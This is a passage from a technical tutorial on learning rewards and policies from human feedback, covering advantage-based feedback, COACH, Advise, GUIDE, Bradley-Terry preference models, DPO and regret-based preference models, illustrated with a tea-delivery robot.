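The advantage function predicts this change of sign, because it compares an action with what the learner normally does. But it doesn't fit the middle group's mean score of −18.3. In that group, the dog did exactly what it had done before, so the step had an advantage of zero. These participants may have been punishing the dog for failing to improve after two rounds of training.

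Advantage also explains why praise fades. Let $p$ be the probability that the tea robot starts by going into the hall, and suppose it otherwise takes the rug. With the Q values of 8 and 4 from earlier,

$$V(\text{start}) = 8p + 4(1-p) = 4 + 4p$$

$$A(\text{hall}) = 8 - (4 + 4p) = 4(1-p)$$

The hall should score 4 when the robot always takes the rug, 2 when it takes each route half the time, 0.4 when it takes the hall 90% of the time, and 0 when it always takes the hall. In general, as a policy settles on one action, $V$ approaches that action's Q value, so the difference between them approaches zero.

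The same calculation explains why a teacher might reward a mediocre action and later punish it. Suppose a third route, through the garden, is worth 6. Its advantage is +2 for a robot that always crosses the rug, but −2 for one that always uses the hall. Animal trainers similarly reward a rough attempt at a trick and then demand something better.

Several earlier studies found that people give less feedback as training goes on, and teachers' fatigue may account for part of that decline. MacGlashan and colleagues accept this possibility, but they point out that the dog experiment measured whether people praised or punished a step, not how often they responded. All the participants had sat through the same two rounds, so fatigue can't explain why one group tended to praise the step and the other to punish it.

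### Updating the policy without a critic

MacGlashan and colleagues built their learning method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), around the advantage interpretation. An ordinary actor-critic method has two parts that learn. The actor is the policy, and the critic is an estimate of V. After each move, the critic computes

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

which compares how well the move turned out with what the critic expected. If V is accurate, $\delta$ equals the advantage on average. For a tea robot that goes round by the hall, without discounting, the first move gives −1 + 9 − 8 = 0, and crossing the rug gives 4 − 8 = −4. These match the advantages calculated earlier.

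COACH updates the policy with the advantage rule given at the start of this section, but replaces $\delta$ with the teacher's score. The machine therefore doesn't need a critic or a reward function.

The mathematical justification comes from the formula for improving a policy by small steps. In each state, the best direction of change is

$$\sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a)$$

Subtracting $V(s)$ from every Q value leaves this sum unchanged. The action probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes add up to zero and the terms containing $V(s)$ cancel. The machine can therefore use either Q or the advantage as the score. If the scores equal one of these on average, COACH converges to a policy that no small change can improve.

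For example, let $\theta$ be the log-odds that the tea robot chooses the hall rather than the rug. Then $\nabla_\theta \log \pi(\text{hall})$ is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that it chooses the hall. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $p = 0.5$, the teacher's score of 2 raises $\theta$ by 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which raises $p$ from 50% to 52.5%. At $p = 0.9$, the score of 0.4 raises $\theta$ by only 0.004. The changes shrink as the behaviour improves, so the teacher doesn't have to announce when training is over.

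Silence also leaves the policy unchanged in COACH, because it counts as a score of zero. A teacher can therefore stop giving feedback because the robot is performing well or because they are tired, without affecting the policy. By contrast, a learner that treats silence as a reward of zero lowers its estimate of the value of a route that once earned +1 per move.

To give exact advantages, however, the teacher would need to know the probability of every action the machine might take. Real teachers have to estimate these probabilities by watching the machine, and the virtual-dog results show only that teachers' scores change in roughly the right direction.

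One of the researchers used COACH to train a wheeled robot in five behaviours, including following a ball and going back and forth between two objects. The robot learned each in less than two minutes. With TAMER, it learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that combined skills taught separately. The test shows that COACH can work on a real robot, but not how well it works for ordinary users, because the only trainer was an expert who knew how the method worked.

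### Right or wrong, with some mistakes

*Policy shaping* treats feedback as evidence about which action is correct. (The term has nothing to do with the animal-training strategy described above, which has the same name in the literature.) Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, assume that each "right" or "wrong" label is correct with probability $C$. Let $\Delta$ be the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones. Their method, Advise, gives the probability that the action is right as

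$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

For $C = 0.8$, one "right" label gives a probability of 80%, two give 94% and three give 98%. Equal numbers of "right" and "wrong" labels give 50%. If $C = 0.5$, the teacher is guessing, and the probability stays at 50% however many labels they give.

When only one action in a state can be right, labels for the other actions count as well. The machine then chooses each action with a probability proportional to

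$$C^{\Delta_a}(1-C)^{\sum_{j \ne a} \Delta_j}$$

Suppose the hall has three "right" labels and one "wrong", and the rug has one "wrong". The tallies are 2 and −1, so the results are 0.8² × 0.2⁻¹ = 3.2 for the hall and 0.8⁻¹ × 0.2² = 0.05 for the rug. After rescaling these to sum to 1, the robot's probability of choosing the hall is 98%.

Advise then multiplies these probabilities by the ones the machine has learned from the task's own rewards, and rescales again. If the robot's own experience gives the hall a 30% chance of being best, the combined figure is about 96%.

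Repeated praise can't create a rewarding loop, because the labels only make the machine more certain about an action and don't add up along a route. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, objected that counting labels turns them into values after all. The tally is a number attached to an action, but it measures the strength of the evidence, not how much the action is worth. Ten "right" labels for taking the hall don't imply that it is ten times as good as an action with one.

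Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with three other ways of using feedback in small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. One of these, reward shaping, adds the teacher's score to the game's own reward. On a scale where 0 is learning without a teacher, the results were:

| Feedback | Pac-Man: Advise | Pac-Man: reward shaping | Frogger: Advise | Frogger: reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
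| After every action, always correct | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| After half of actions, 80% correct | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

Advise was clearly better with perfect feedback but slightly worse in Pac-Man with imperfect feedback. The researchers also gave Advise an advantage by supplying the true value of $C$ and tuning the other methods on perfect feedback. The teacher was a program that made random mistakes, while people's mistakes tend to have a pattern. If a person praises the garden route early on and punishes it later, the tally will end up near zero, even though every score made sense at the time. According to the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, a later study confirmed that Advise works with human teachers.

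### Asking how things will turn out

All these methods infer what the teacher meant from a click. Another option is to ask the teacher for a value directly, with a question such as "How likely is the robot to deliver a full cup from here?"

To answer, the teacher has to predict what each action will cause and what the robot will do next. Suppose that from the hall, the robot carries on to the door with probability $q$, and otherwise goes back to the start and crosses the rug. Carrying on is worth 9. Going back is worth −1 + 4 = 3, so without discounting,

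$$V(\text{hall}) = 9q + 3(1-q) = 3 + 6q$$

A teacher who knows the house perfectly but doesn't know how the robot behaves can't give this number, because it depends on how often the robot turns back. It is 6 for a robot that turns back half the time and 8.4 for one that turns back 10% of the time.

The teacher's answer therefore becomes outdated as the policy improves. If the teacher values the hall at 6 and the robot then learns to carry on every time, the old judgement is 3 too low. A robot that keeps training on that judgement will undervalue the hall.

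Old value judgements can even make the wrong action look better. Entering the hall gives a reward of −1, so going there is worth $2 + 6q$, compared with 4 for the rug. If the robot carries on less than a third of the time, the rug is the better first move. A teacher who predicts the robot's behaviour accurately should then discourage it from entering the hall, even though it may need to practise that step.

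The teacher can avoid this by assuming that the robot will act well from now on. The hall is then worth 9 at every stage of training. But this value overstates how well a robot that can't yet get through the door will do, so it is a poor basis for deciding whether to step in.

*Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, by Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, compared similar assumptions using simulated teachers. The learner had to cross a grid to a goal without entering prohibited rooms. One teacher scored each move by its long-term advantage under the learner's current policy. With this teacher, learners with a high discount factor reached the goal but broke many rules, while learners with a low discount factor broke few rules but hardly ever reached the goal. Another teacher judged each move as if the learner would act perfectly afterwards, and added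 a penalty if the move immediately broke a rule. Learners with a high discount factor then reached the goal and broke few rules.

Hsiung and colleagues attribute the difference to the learner treating each score as a comment on its latest action, which was closer to what the second teacher meant. But the teachers differed in several ways at once, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of assuming good behaviour. It also doesn't show whether people could make either kind of forecast accurately.

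Value judgements are most useful in long tasks. Suppose a teacher rates the reward of each step in a 100-step task, with a random error of about 0.5 each time. The errors partly cancel, so the total is off by about 0.5 × √100 = 5. A single forecast of the return that is off by 3 would be more accurate. Consistent errors are worse because they don't cancel, so being 0.1 too generous at every step adds 10 to the total. In a three-step task like the tea delivery, the random errors put the total off by only about 0.9, and rating each step is probably easier than forecasting.

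Value judgements can also help when the teacher can see that things are going badly but can't say which step caused the problem, as seems to have happened in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study of takeovers. When the result is easy to observe, a machine can train its value function on recorded outcomes, without the teacher having to forecast them.

A value judgement can also replace praise without creating profitable loops. The machine gives itself a bonus for each change in the teacher's estimate:

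$$\text{bonus} = \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

With estimates of 8 at the start and 9 in the hall, and no discounting, entering the hall earns +1 and stepping back earns −1, so a round trip earns nothing. Griffith and colleagues note that extra rewards are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if they have this form, called potential-based, and that human praise often doesn't. As long as each state's estimate stays fixed, even a wrong estimate can't give the learner a net reward for circling, though it may slow learning.

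### Delay, scales and attention

Giving a thumbs up to a recorded clip was one of the easiest forms of teaching in the experiment by Koppol and colleagues. Rating a machine while it moves is harder, in several ways that are not apparent when rating a recording.

Teachers typically respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to judge. The wheeled robot in the COACH experiment chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it had chosen 6 to 24 more actions by the time a score arrived. If it applied the score to its latest action, it would often reward the wrong one.

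TAMER allows for the teacher's delay by spreading each score over recent actions, in proportion to the chance that the teacher meant each one. For the car on the hill, Knox and Stone assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. The car acted about every 0.15 seconds, so a score given at the end of a step assigns no credit to that step, 25% to the one before it and 37.5% to each of the two before that. COACH instead matches each score with the action from a fixed number of steps earlier. It also gives some credit to older actions, and the teacher can choose a stronger reward that reaches much further back.

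The rating scale can also drift, a problem that preferences avoid because they don't use a scale. Knox and Stone suggested in 2009 that people raise their standards as the machine improves, so the same behaviour earns a lower score later. They therefore wanted the learning method to adapt to changing standards. Giving more weight to recent scores helps, but it also makes older lessons easier to forget.

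Teachers also differ in how they give feedback. Zhang and colleagues describe research in which some people rewarded correct actions and ignored mistakes, some did the reverse, and others gave little feedback at all. Silence after an action can therefore mean approval from one person and disapproval from another. Clear instructions can remove some of this ambiguity. In another experiment the paper describes, researchers changed what teachers meant by silence by telling them how the machine would interpret it.

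Prompts that draw a larger share of favourable ratings, like those in the virtual workshop run by Coroiu and colleagues, would be particularly risky for a machine that adds up praise.

*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) replaced the buttons with a continuous scale. Teachers hovered a mouse over a window to show how well the machine was doing at each moment, so every action received a score. The researchers assumed a constant feedback delay of two seconds for a bowling game and one second for two games in a maze.

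Fifty people with no training in the tasks each gave 10 minutes of feedback per game. In the maze games, the machine had to find a treasure or catch an opponent. With the 15 teachers who did best on cognitive tests, GUIDE raised the success rate in these games by up to 30% compared with the same learning method without a teacher. It also beat an updated version of TAMER, but this doesn't cleanly test what scores mean, because GUIDE also used the game's rewards, while the TAMER version used only the teacher's scores. In bowling, all the methods performed about equally well.

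GUIDE adds the teacher's scores to the game's rewards and uses a discount factor of 0.99, the combination that made Knox and Stone's robots go in circles. The rules of the maze games probably prevented this. The games deducted 1 point for each step and the teacher's scale ran from −1 to +1, so wandering could never earn a positive total. In a game with no such deduction, the same method might encourage the machine to keep collecting high scores from the teacher without ever finding the treasure.

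The teachers' abilities seemed to matter too. People who did better on tests of mentally rotating and fitting shapes tended to train better machines. The strength of the overall link is unclear, because the correlation printed in the paper is 7.522 and correlations can't exceed 1.

Zhang, Ji and colleagues argue that hovering is more natural than clicking, but they did not measure how much mental effort it takes. A teacher using buttons can look away between clicks, at least with TAMER or COACH. With a continuous scale, a mouse left in one place still sends a score, so scores sent while the teacher is not paying attention are recorded as if they were judgements.

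GUIDE limits the time this takes by training a second network to imitate the teacher's scores and replace the teacher after 10 minutes. The network predicts a score from the state and action alone. If people judge a machine by comparison with its past behaviour, as the virtual-dog experiment suggests, the network's scores will still reflect the teacher's standards from those first 10 minutes after the machine has improved beyond them.

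## Preferences between two behaviours

Preferences avoid the problem of rating scales that drift, but each answer gives the machine only a choice, without a numerical score. To learn rewards from these choices, the machine needs an assumption about how people's choices depend on rewards.

### From choices to a reward model

Most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a score and assumes that the chance of someone choosing one option over another depends only on the difference between their scores. With the return $G$ as the score,

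$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta G(A)}}{e^{\beta G(A)} + e^{\beta G(B)}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,[G(A) - G(B)]\big)$$

Here $A \succ B$ means that the teacher prefers $A$ to $B$, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability. The preference formula is the same as the maximum-entropy formula for demonstrations, except that the teacher chooses between two trajectories instead of among all possible ones. A teacher with $\beta = 1$ therefore again has a 98% chance of picking the long route over the rug.

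To fit a reward model $\hat r$, the machine looks for scores that make the teacher's actual choices as likely as possible. It minimises

$$L(\hat r) = -\sum \log \sigma\big(\hat r(\text{chosen}) - \hat r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

The $\beta$ drops out because, as with demonstrations, the data can't separate it from the scale of the rewards. If the reward model gives both routes the same score, the comparison adds 0.69 to the loss. If the chosen route scores 2 points higher, the comparison adds only 0.13, and if it scores 2 points lower, the comparison adds 2.13. For a clip with several steps, the score is the sum of the predicted rewards, so the machine learns a reward for each step even though the teacher judged only the whole clip.

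Estimating the size of the gap between two scores requires some inconsistency in the teachers' answers. If teachers pick the long route 9 times out of 10, the best-fitting gap is ln 9, or about 2.2. If they pick it every time, the size of the gap remains unknown, as it does with demonstrations.

The machine then trains a policy to earn high scores from the reward model. A robot can use ordinary reinforcement learning with $\hat r$ in place of a written reward. A language model writes answers, the reward model scores each finished answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores are less reliable for answers unlike any that people compared, so the training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model:

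$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(x, y)\big] - \kappa\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the language model before this stage of training. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the original ones, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty.

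### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, fits a policy to the same comparisons without a separate reward model. It relies on the fact that the penalised problem above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)/\kappa}$$

The best policy takes the original probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that they add up to 1. Nobody can calculate $Z(x)$ for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But we can rearrange the equation to express the reward in terms of the policy:

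$$\hat r(x, y) = \kappa \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \kappa \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the terms with $Z(x)$ cancel. With $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss becomes

$$L(\pi) = -\sum \log \sigma\left(\kappa \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \kappa \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

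Everything in this formula is a probability that the two language models can calculate. (Papers on DPO usually write $\beta$ for $\kappa$.)

Suppose the tea robot starts out taking each route half the time, and $\kappa = 2$. A reward gap of 4 multiplies the odds of the long route by $e^{4/2}$, or about 7.4, so the best policy takes it 88% of the time. DPO uses the same relation in reverse. If a policy takes the long route 88% of the time, the implied reward gap is 4.

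DPO doesn't require training a separate reward model or generating new answers during training. But in its basic form it learns only from the recorded pairs, whereas a reward model can also score answers that nobody has compared. DPO's loss depends only on how the two answers' probabilities change relative to each other, so it can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

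### What do people compare?

The formulas so far assume that the teacher compares total rewards. When the teacher sees only short clips, this usually means the partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead compare how far each clip departs from the best possible behaviour. They call this the regret:

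$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t, a_t)$$

The stars mean that the machine behaves as well as possible afterwards. A perfect clip has a regret of 0, and every mistake adds to it. Both models use the Bradley-Terry formula, but the regret model gives the higher probability to the clip with less regret.

Suppose a teacher sees only the tea robot's first move in each direction. With $\beta = 1$, the two models make almost opposite predictions:

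| First move | Into the hall | Over the rug |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | 4 |
| Regret | 8 − 8 = 0 | 8 − 4 = 4 |
| Probability of being preferred, by partial return | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| Probability of being preferred, by regret | 0.982 | 0.018 |

If the teacher sees both complete routes, both models predict that the teacher will choose the long route 98% of the time, because its return is 8 rather than 4 and its regret is 0 rather than 4. Their predictions differ for the first moves because the clip of the hall stops before the tea arrives, and partial return excludes anything that happens after the clip.

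Knox and colleagues give the example of two cars near a brick wall. One is speeding towards the wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends. The other escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. The scrape lowers its reward, so the car that is about to crash has the higher partial return.

The models can also disagree when outcomes depend on luck. A winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but buying it was a poor decision on average, so it also has positive regret. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* therefore distinguishes a third model, based on the change in expected return, which is the sum of the rewards in the clip and any change in the machine's expected future return. This equals negative regret when actions have predictable results, but it is positive for the winning ticket because it includes the effect of luck.

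### Which model fits people better

To test the models, Knox and colleagues taught people a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move lost a few points, depending on the road. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

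Each model's average loss measured how well it predicted the answers. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69, while the partial return model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. Neither model predicted individual answers very precisely, partly because participants could answer "same", which neither model allows for. But participants clearly considered more than the rewards in the clip. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, they tended to prefer the clip that left the van with better prospects.

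With small sets of preferences, the regret model produced a near-optimal policy more often than the partial return model did. With large sets, both models always produced one, though the regret model's policies usually scored slightly higher. These results include a second batch of preferences that Knox and colleagues collected solely to help the partial return model. Without that batch, the partial return model's policies were worse than moving at random.

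The test covered one small game, and the researchers had taught the participants its rewards. The regret model also depends on people recognising good behaviour, which they are less likely to do outside their expertise.

### What the answers can reveal

Knox and colleagues also asked how much a machine could learn from unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of clips if people followed one of the models perfectly. They proved that preferences based on regret are always enough to find a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. No clip can have a regret below 0, and only clips without mistakes have a regret of exactly 0. Those clips therefore rank highest, and together they show which actions are best in every state.

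Preferences based on partial return can fail to identify the best policies in several situations, including when the teacher never makes a mistake. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a gamble has an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking because it earns 0.5 on average. If the prize were 9, the gamble would lose 0.5 on average, but the teacher would still rank winning first, the safe result second and losing last. A teacher who sometimes makes mistakes would reveal the size of the prize, because larger differences in return produce fewer mistakes.

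Partial return also fails when routes can have different lengths. Adding the same number to every reward doesn't change preferences between equally long clips, because both returns change by the same amount, but it can change which route is best. If the tea robot's reward model is 3 too low for every move, comparisons of single moves will never reveal the error. But the long route will be worth 8 − 9 = −1 and the rug 4 − 3 = 1, so the robot will cross the rug.

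Finally, if each clip contains only one action, partial return says nothing about the discount factor, because there are no later rewards to discount.

These proofs show that people's answers would be more informative if they followed the regret model, not that people do follow it. The regret model is also harder to use. Calculating regret requires the best policy for a reward function that the machine is still learning, and that policy changes with every update. Knox and colleagues approximated regret in their small grids by working out a set of policies in advance, which would be difficult for a language model. A later method, contrastive preference learning, avoids the problem by fitting a policy directly to preferences based on regret, much as DPO does for single answers.

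### When the learned reward is really an advantage

If people judge by regret but the machine assumes they judge by partial return, the machine doesn't learn the reward function. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, point out that the two models have the same mathematical form. Both add up a number for each action in a clip and compare the clips' totals. If the teacher's choices depend on regret, the numbers that best fit those choices approximate the optimal advantage $A^*$. For the tea robot's first moves, the advantages are 0 for the hall and −4 for the rug, although the rewards are −1 and 4.

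Exact advantages work surprisingly well as rewards. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all the others have negative advantages, so the robot can earn a total of 0 only by acting perfectly. The discount factor doesn't change which policy is best. Learning is also faster, because each action's advantage already includes its long-run consequences. In Knox and colleagues' experiments on 100 simulated tasks, machines learned faster from an estimated advantage than from the true reward.

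The problem is that preferences between clips of equal length determine only the differences between the numbers. The whole set can be too high or too low, and the table shows what happens to the tea robot if it adds them up as rewards without discounting:

| Learned values | Long route | Over the rug | Into the hall and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact advantages | 0 | −4 | −2 |
| 3 too high for every move | 9 | −1 | 4 |
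| 3 too low for every move | −9 | −7 | −8 |

With exact advantages, the robot takes the long route. If the advantages are too high, it can gain 4 points for each trip into the hall and back, so it repeats the trip forever. If they are too low, every extra move loses points, so it crosses the rug to finish sooner.

A robot that chooses the highest-value action in each state avoids this. It would choose the hall at the start in all three cases, because a constant error doesn't change the ranking of the actions. This method also needs no further reinforcement learning.

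In 1,080 simulated runs, Knox and colleagues compared this simple rule with treating the learned values as rewards. The results differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which method would do better from whether any loop had a positive total and whether the best policy should end the task. Including the moments after a task ends reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them. These moments are always worth 0, so they help to fix the level of the other values. A program that followed the regret model generated all the preferences.

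An advantage is also less reusable than a reward because, like any value, it can become outdated when the environment changes, such as when somebody rolls up the tea robot's rug. So preferences can yield something closer to a value function, even when it is called a reward model in the software.

Knox and colleagues apply the same argument to language models. The usual training method treats a whole answer as one action and ignores its effect on the rest of the conversation, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. This is hard to justify if the scores are rewards, because a clarifying question gives little immediate help but may lead to a much better answer later. If the scores are advantages, they already account for the later conversation, so choosing the highest-scoring answer is correct. The code is the same under both interpretations. The advantage interpretation requires people to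 consider how the conversation will continue, but doesn't guarantee that they do.

### Teaching people how to judge

Researchers can try to make people's answers fit the preference model instead of changing the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested this in the delivery game. In the first experiment, with 124 people, some participants saw each clip's partial return, some saw its regret, and the rest saw neither. Showing the numbers shifted people's choices towards the matching model and led to better reward functions. But this method can't be used in practice, because calculating the numbers requires already knowing the true rewards.

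In the second experiment, groups of ten instead learned to judge by partial return or by regret, practised with feedback, and then compared 50 pairs of clips without help. Both groups followed their rule more closely than an untrained group. Training in regret produced better reward functions, but training in partial return produced worse ones, even though these were learned on the assumption that people were judging by partial return. The researchers attribute this to gaps in the information that partial-return preferences provide. Participants also agreed more with the regret rule, at 6.3 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.2 for partial return.

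Training in partial return still influenced people's choices when they also had to learn a second game, but training in regret did not. Compared with the partial return group, the regret group agreed more with its rule but found it harder to focus and felt less able to apply the rule. This is some evidence that deliberately working out regret is demanding, although untrained people seem to approximate it intuitively.

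The easiest approach is to reword the question. Nine people per group answered one of three questions: "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?". Asking about outcomes moved people slightly but significantly towards judging by partial return. Asking about decision-making had no significant effect on their choices, perhaps because people already judged partly by regret. Both rewordings led to somewhat better reward functions than the neutral question. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question meant to make people judge by change in expected return moved them towards regret instead, so the effect of a new wording is hard to predict.

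Understanding the game was a larger obstacle than the wording. The researchers excluded 33 of the 60 people in the main experiment on wording because they failed a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep.

### One bit at a time

Comparing two behaviours takes extra effort because the teacher must watch and remember both, yet each answer gives the machine at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. Ten answers can distinguish at most $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible reward functions. A five-star rating can carry up to $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits.

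Near-ties yield especially little information for the teacher's effort. If two routes differ in return by only 0.1, a teacher with $\beta = 1$ picks the better one 52% of the time. The teacher may spend a long time looking for a difference and still give an almost random answer. If "same" is an allowed answer, the teacher doesn't have to guess, and the machine learns that the routes are close.

A signal that can carry less information can still train a robot faster if people use it more reliably. Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Robot Task Learning*, asked 30 people with little experience of robots to teach one to catch a ball in a cup. The ball hung from the cup on a string, and the robot started from a demonstrated movement that narrowly failed. Some participants gave each attempt one to five stars, and the robot updated its movement after every ten ratings. The others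 chose the better of two attempts, and the robot used the chosen movement as its next starting point. Both kinds of feedback changed the robot's policy directly, without a reward model.

| Average | Stars | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts up to and including the first catch | 36 | 19 |
| Share of attempts that caught the ball | 18% | 30% |
| Teaching time | 389 seconds | 432 seconds |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 1 to 5) | 1.9 | 2.1 |

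The differences in learning were significant, but those in time and workload were not. Participants also rated the usability and enjoyment of the two methods about equally. The robot made its first catch after about ten answers with preferences, each covering two attempts, and after 36 answers with star ratings.

Interviews suggest one reason is that many people who used stars changed their standards. At first they gave five stars when the ball came near the cup, but later only when it went in. People who gave preferences kept the same strategy, usually judging by the distance between the ball and the cup. But they had trouble with near-ties. Three complained that the movements were too similar, and six said they had been unsure or found it difficult to judge.

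The preference method might have won simply because its learning algorithm was better. Hindemith and colleagues therefore replaced the teachers with cameras that measured the distance between the ball and the cup. In 30 runs with each algorithm, the star algorithm caught the ball in 25% of attempts, compared with 19% for the preference algorithm. The number of attempts before the first catch did not differ significantly. The researchers conclude that the teachers caused the original gap.

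That is probably at least partly right, but the cameras gave the star algorithm an exact distance, while people could give it only one of five scores. Some of its improvement may have come from this extra detail. The algorithms also updated at different times. The study therefore shows that people taught better with one complete system than with another, but it doesn't show that preferences always beat ratings.

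### Choosing questions that are easy to answer

The best question for the machine is one whose answer it can't predict but the teacher can give confidently. We can express this as

$$\text{information} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_R\big[H(\text{answer} \mid R)\big]$$

where $H$ is uncertainty in bits and the average covers all the reward functions $R$ that the machine still considers possible. The first term measures how unsure the machine is about the answer. The second measures how unsure it would remain if it knew the teacher's reward function, because the teacher might find the choice difficult. A near-tie scores highly on both, so the terms cancel.

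Suppose the tea robot thinks that a full cup is equally likely to be worth 10 or 100 to the teacher. It knows that the rug route is worth 4 and each extra move costs 1. It can ask the teacher to choose between the rug and detours of different lengths:

| Extra moves in the detour | Chance of choosing the detour if a full cup is worth 10 | If it is worth 100 | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | almost 100% | 0.01 bits |
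| 5 | 27% | almost 100% | 0.53 bits |
| 10 | 0.2% | almost 100% | 0.99 bits |

A question about the usual detour is easy to answer but uninformative, because the teacher would almost certainly choose the detour whatever the cup is worth. If the detour takes ten extra moves, the choice is still easy for the teacher but depends on the cup's value, so the answer gives the machine nearly a full bit of information. This calculation depends on having a good model of the teacher and finding a pair of behaviours that separates the possibilities this clearly.

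With language models, researchers usually have a large collection of existing answers to choose from. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 26 million pairs selected from public collections. They had people label objective, uncontroversial pairs first and discarded pairs when annotators couldn't decide between the answers. In some of the hard cases, both answers asked the user for clarification and differed only in phrasing.

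Pairs that are easy for people to judge may teach the reward model little. Liu and colleagues therefore also looked for pairs similar to those their reward model had ranked wrongly or with low confidence. Language models labelled these pairs, guided by similar examples that people had labelled. Favouring clear cases means the reward model learns less about matters of taste, and the researchers acknowledge that their procedure may not fully capture minority preferences.

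### Long answers, prices and disagreement

Comparing two answers from a language model can take much longer than comparing two short clips. Annotators for Liu and colleagues took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70. A team of fewer than 20 people produced about 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. These figures cover more than reading, because the annotators had to check facts and have code run where necessary, and could use search engines and language models.

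The checking improved the reward model, which started with an average benchmark score of 71.0. Adding data from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score to 71.4. It reached 72.1 when annotators also had a description of what a good answer needed, and 74.2 when they could use tools as well. A quick choice between two long answers may therefore save time but lose much of the benefit.

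Some pairs were too difficult for people without specialist knowledge. Liu and colleagues found that language models with tools were more efficient and reliable than their annotators on mathematics and code, and were the only practical option for some expert material unless they paid specialists. But language models alone agreed with the researchers' verified labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones, while people without such tools agreed on 81% and 76%. People made the verified labels with the help of tools, so the comparison may understate how well unaided people did.

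Agreement between annotators depends heavily on the material and the labels they can choose from. In *TaP* (2025), annotators compared 300 pairs of answers, with ties allowed, and agreed almost 80% of the time. For *SocialArena* (2026), which evaluates the social intelligence of language models, three annotators gave each pair one of four labels. All three agreed on 39% of pairs, only two agreed on 53%, and all three differed on 8%. On average, two annotators therefore agreed about 57% of the time, compared with 25% if they had guessed.

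Language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time in *TaP*, but agreement doesn't make their judgements correct. Liu and colleagues found that different language models had strong biases of their own as annotators.

A standard reward model doesn't capture why people disagree. If 80% of answers favour one option, the Bradley-Terry model fits a reward gap of ln 4, or about 1.4. The gap is the same whether everyone prefers that option but makes a mistake a fifth of the time, or a fifth of the teachers sincerely prefer the other one. More answers from the same people would help in the first case, but in the second they would only measure the split more precisely, and one reward function can't represent both groups. When Liu and colleagues mixed pairs with opposite preferences in early experiments, their reward models tended to learn irrelevant features such as text formatting.

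## Comparing the signals on one scale

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) applies the formula shared by demonstrations and preferences to almost every signal a teacher can give. It treats each signal as a choice from a set of options. Each option stands for a trajectory, and the teacher is more likely to pick an option whose trajectory earns more reward.

### One formula for every signal

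With $C$ for the set of options, $\psi(c)$ for the trajectory that option $c$ stands for and $G$ for its return, the probability of a choice is

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta G(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta G(\psi(c'))}}$$

To apply the formula, a designer has to decide what else the teacher could have done, and what each option means for the robot's behaviour. Jeon and colleagues suggest these answers:

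| Signal | The teacher's options | What the options stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the teacher could have shown | The trajectories themselves |
| Preference | The two trajectories on offer | The trajectories themselves |
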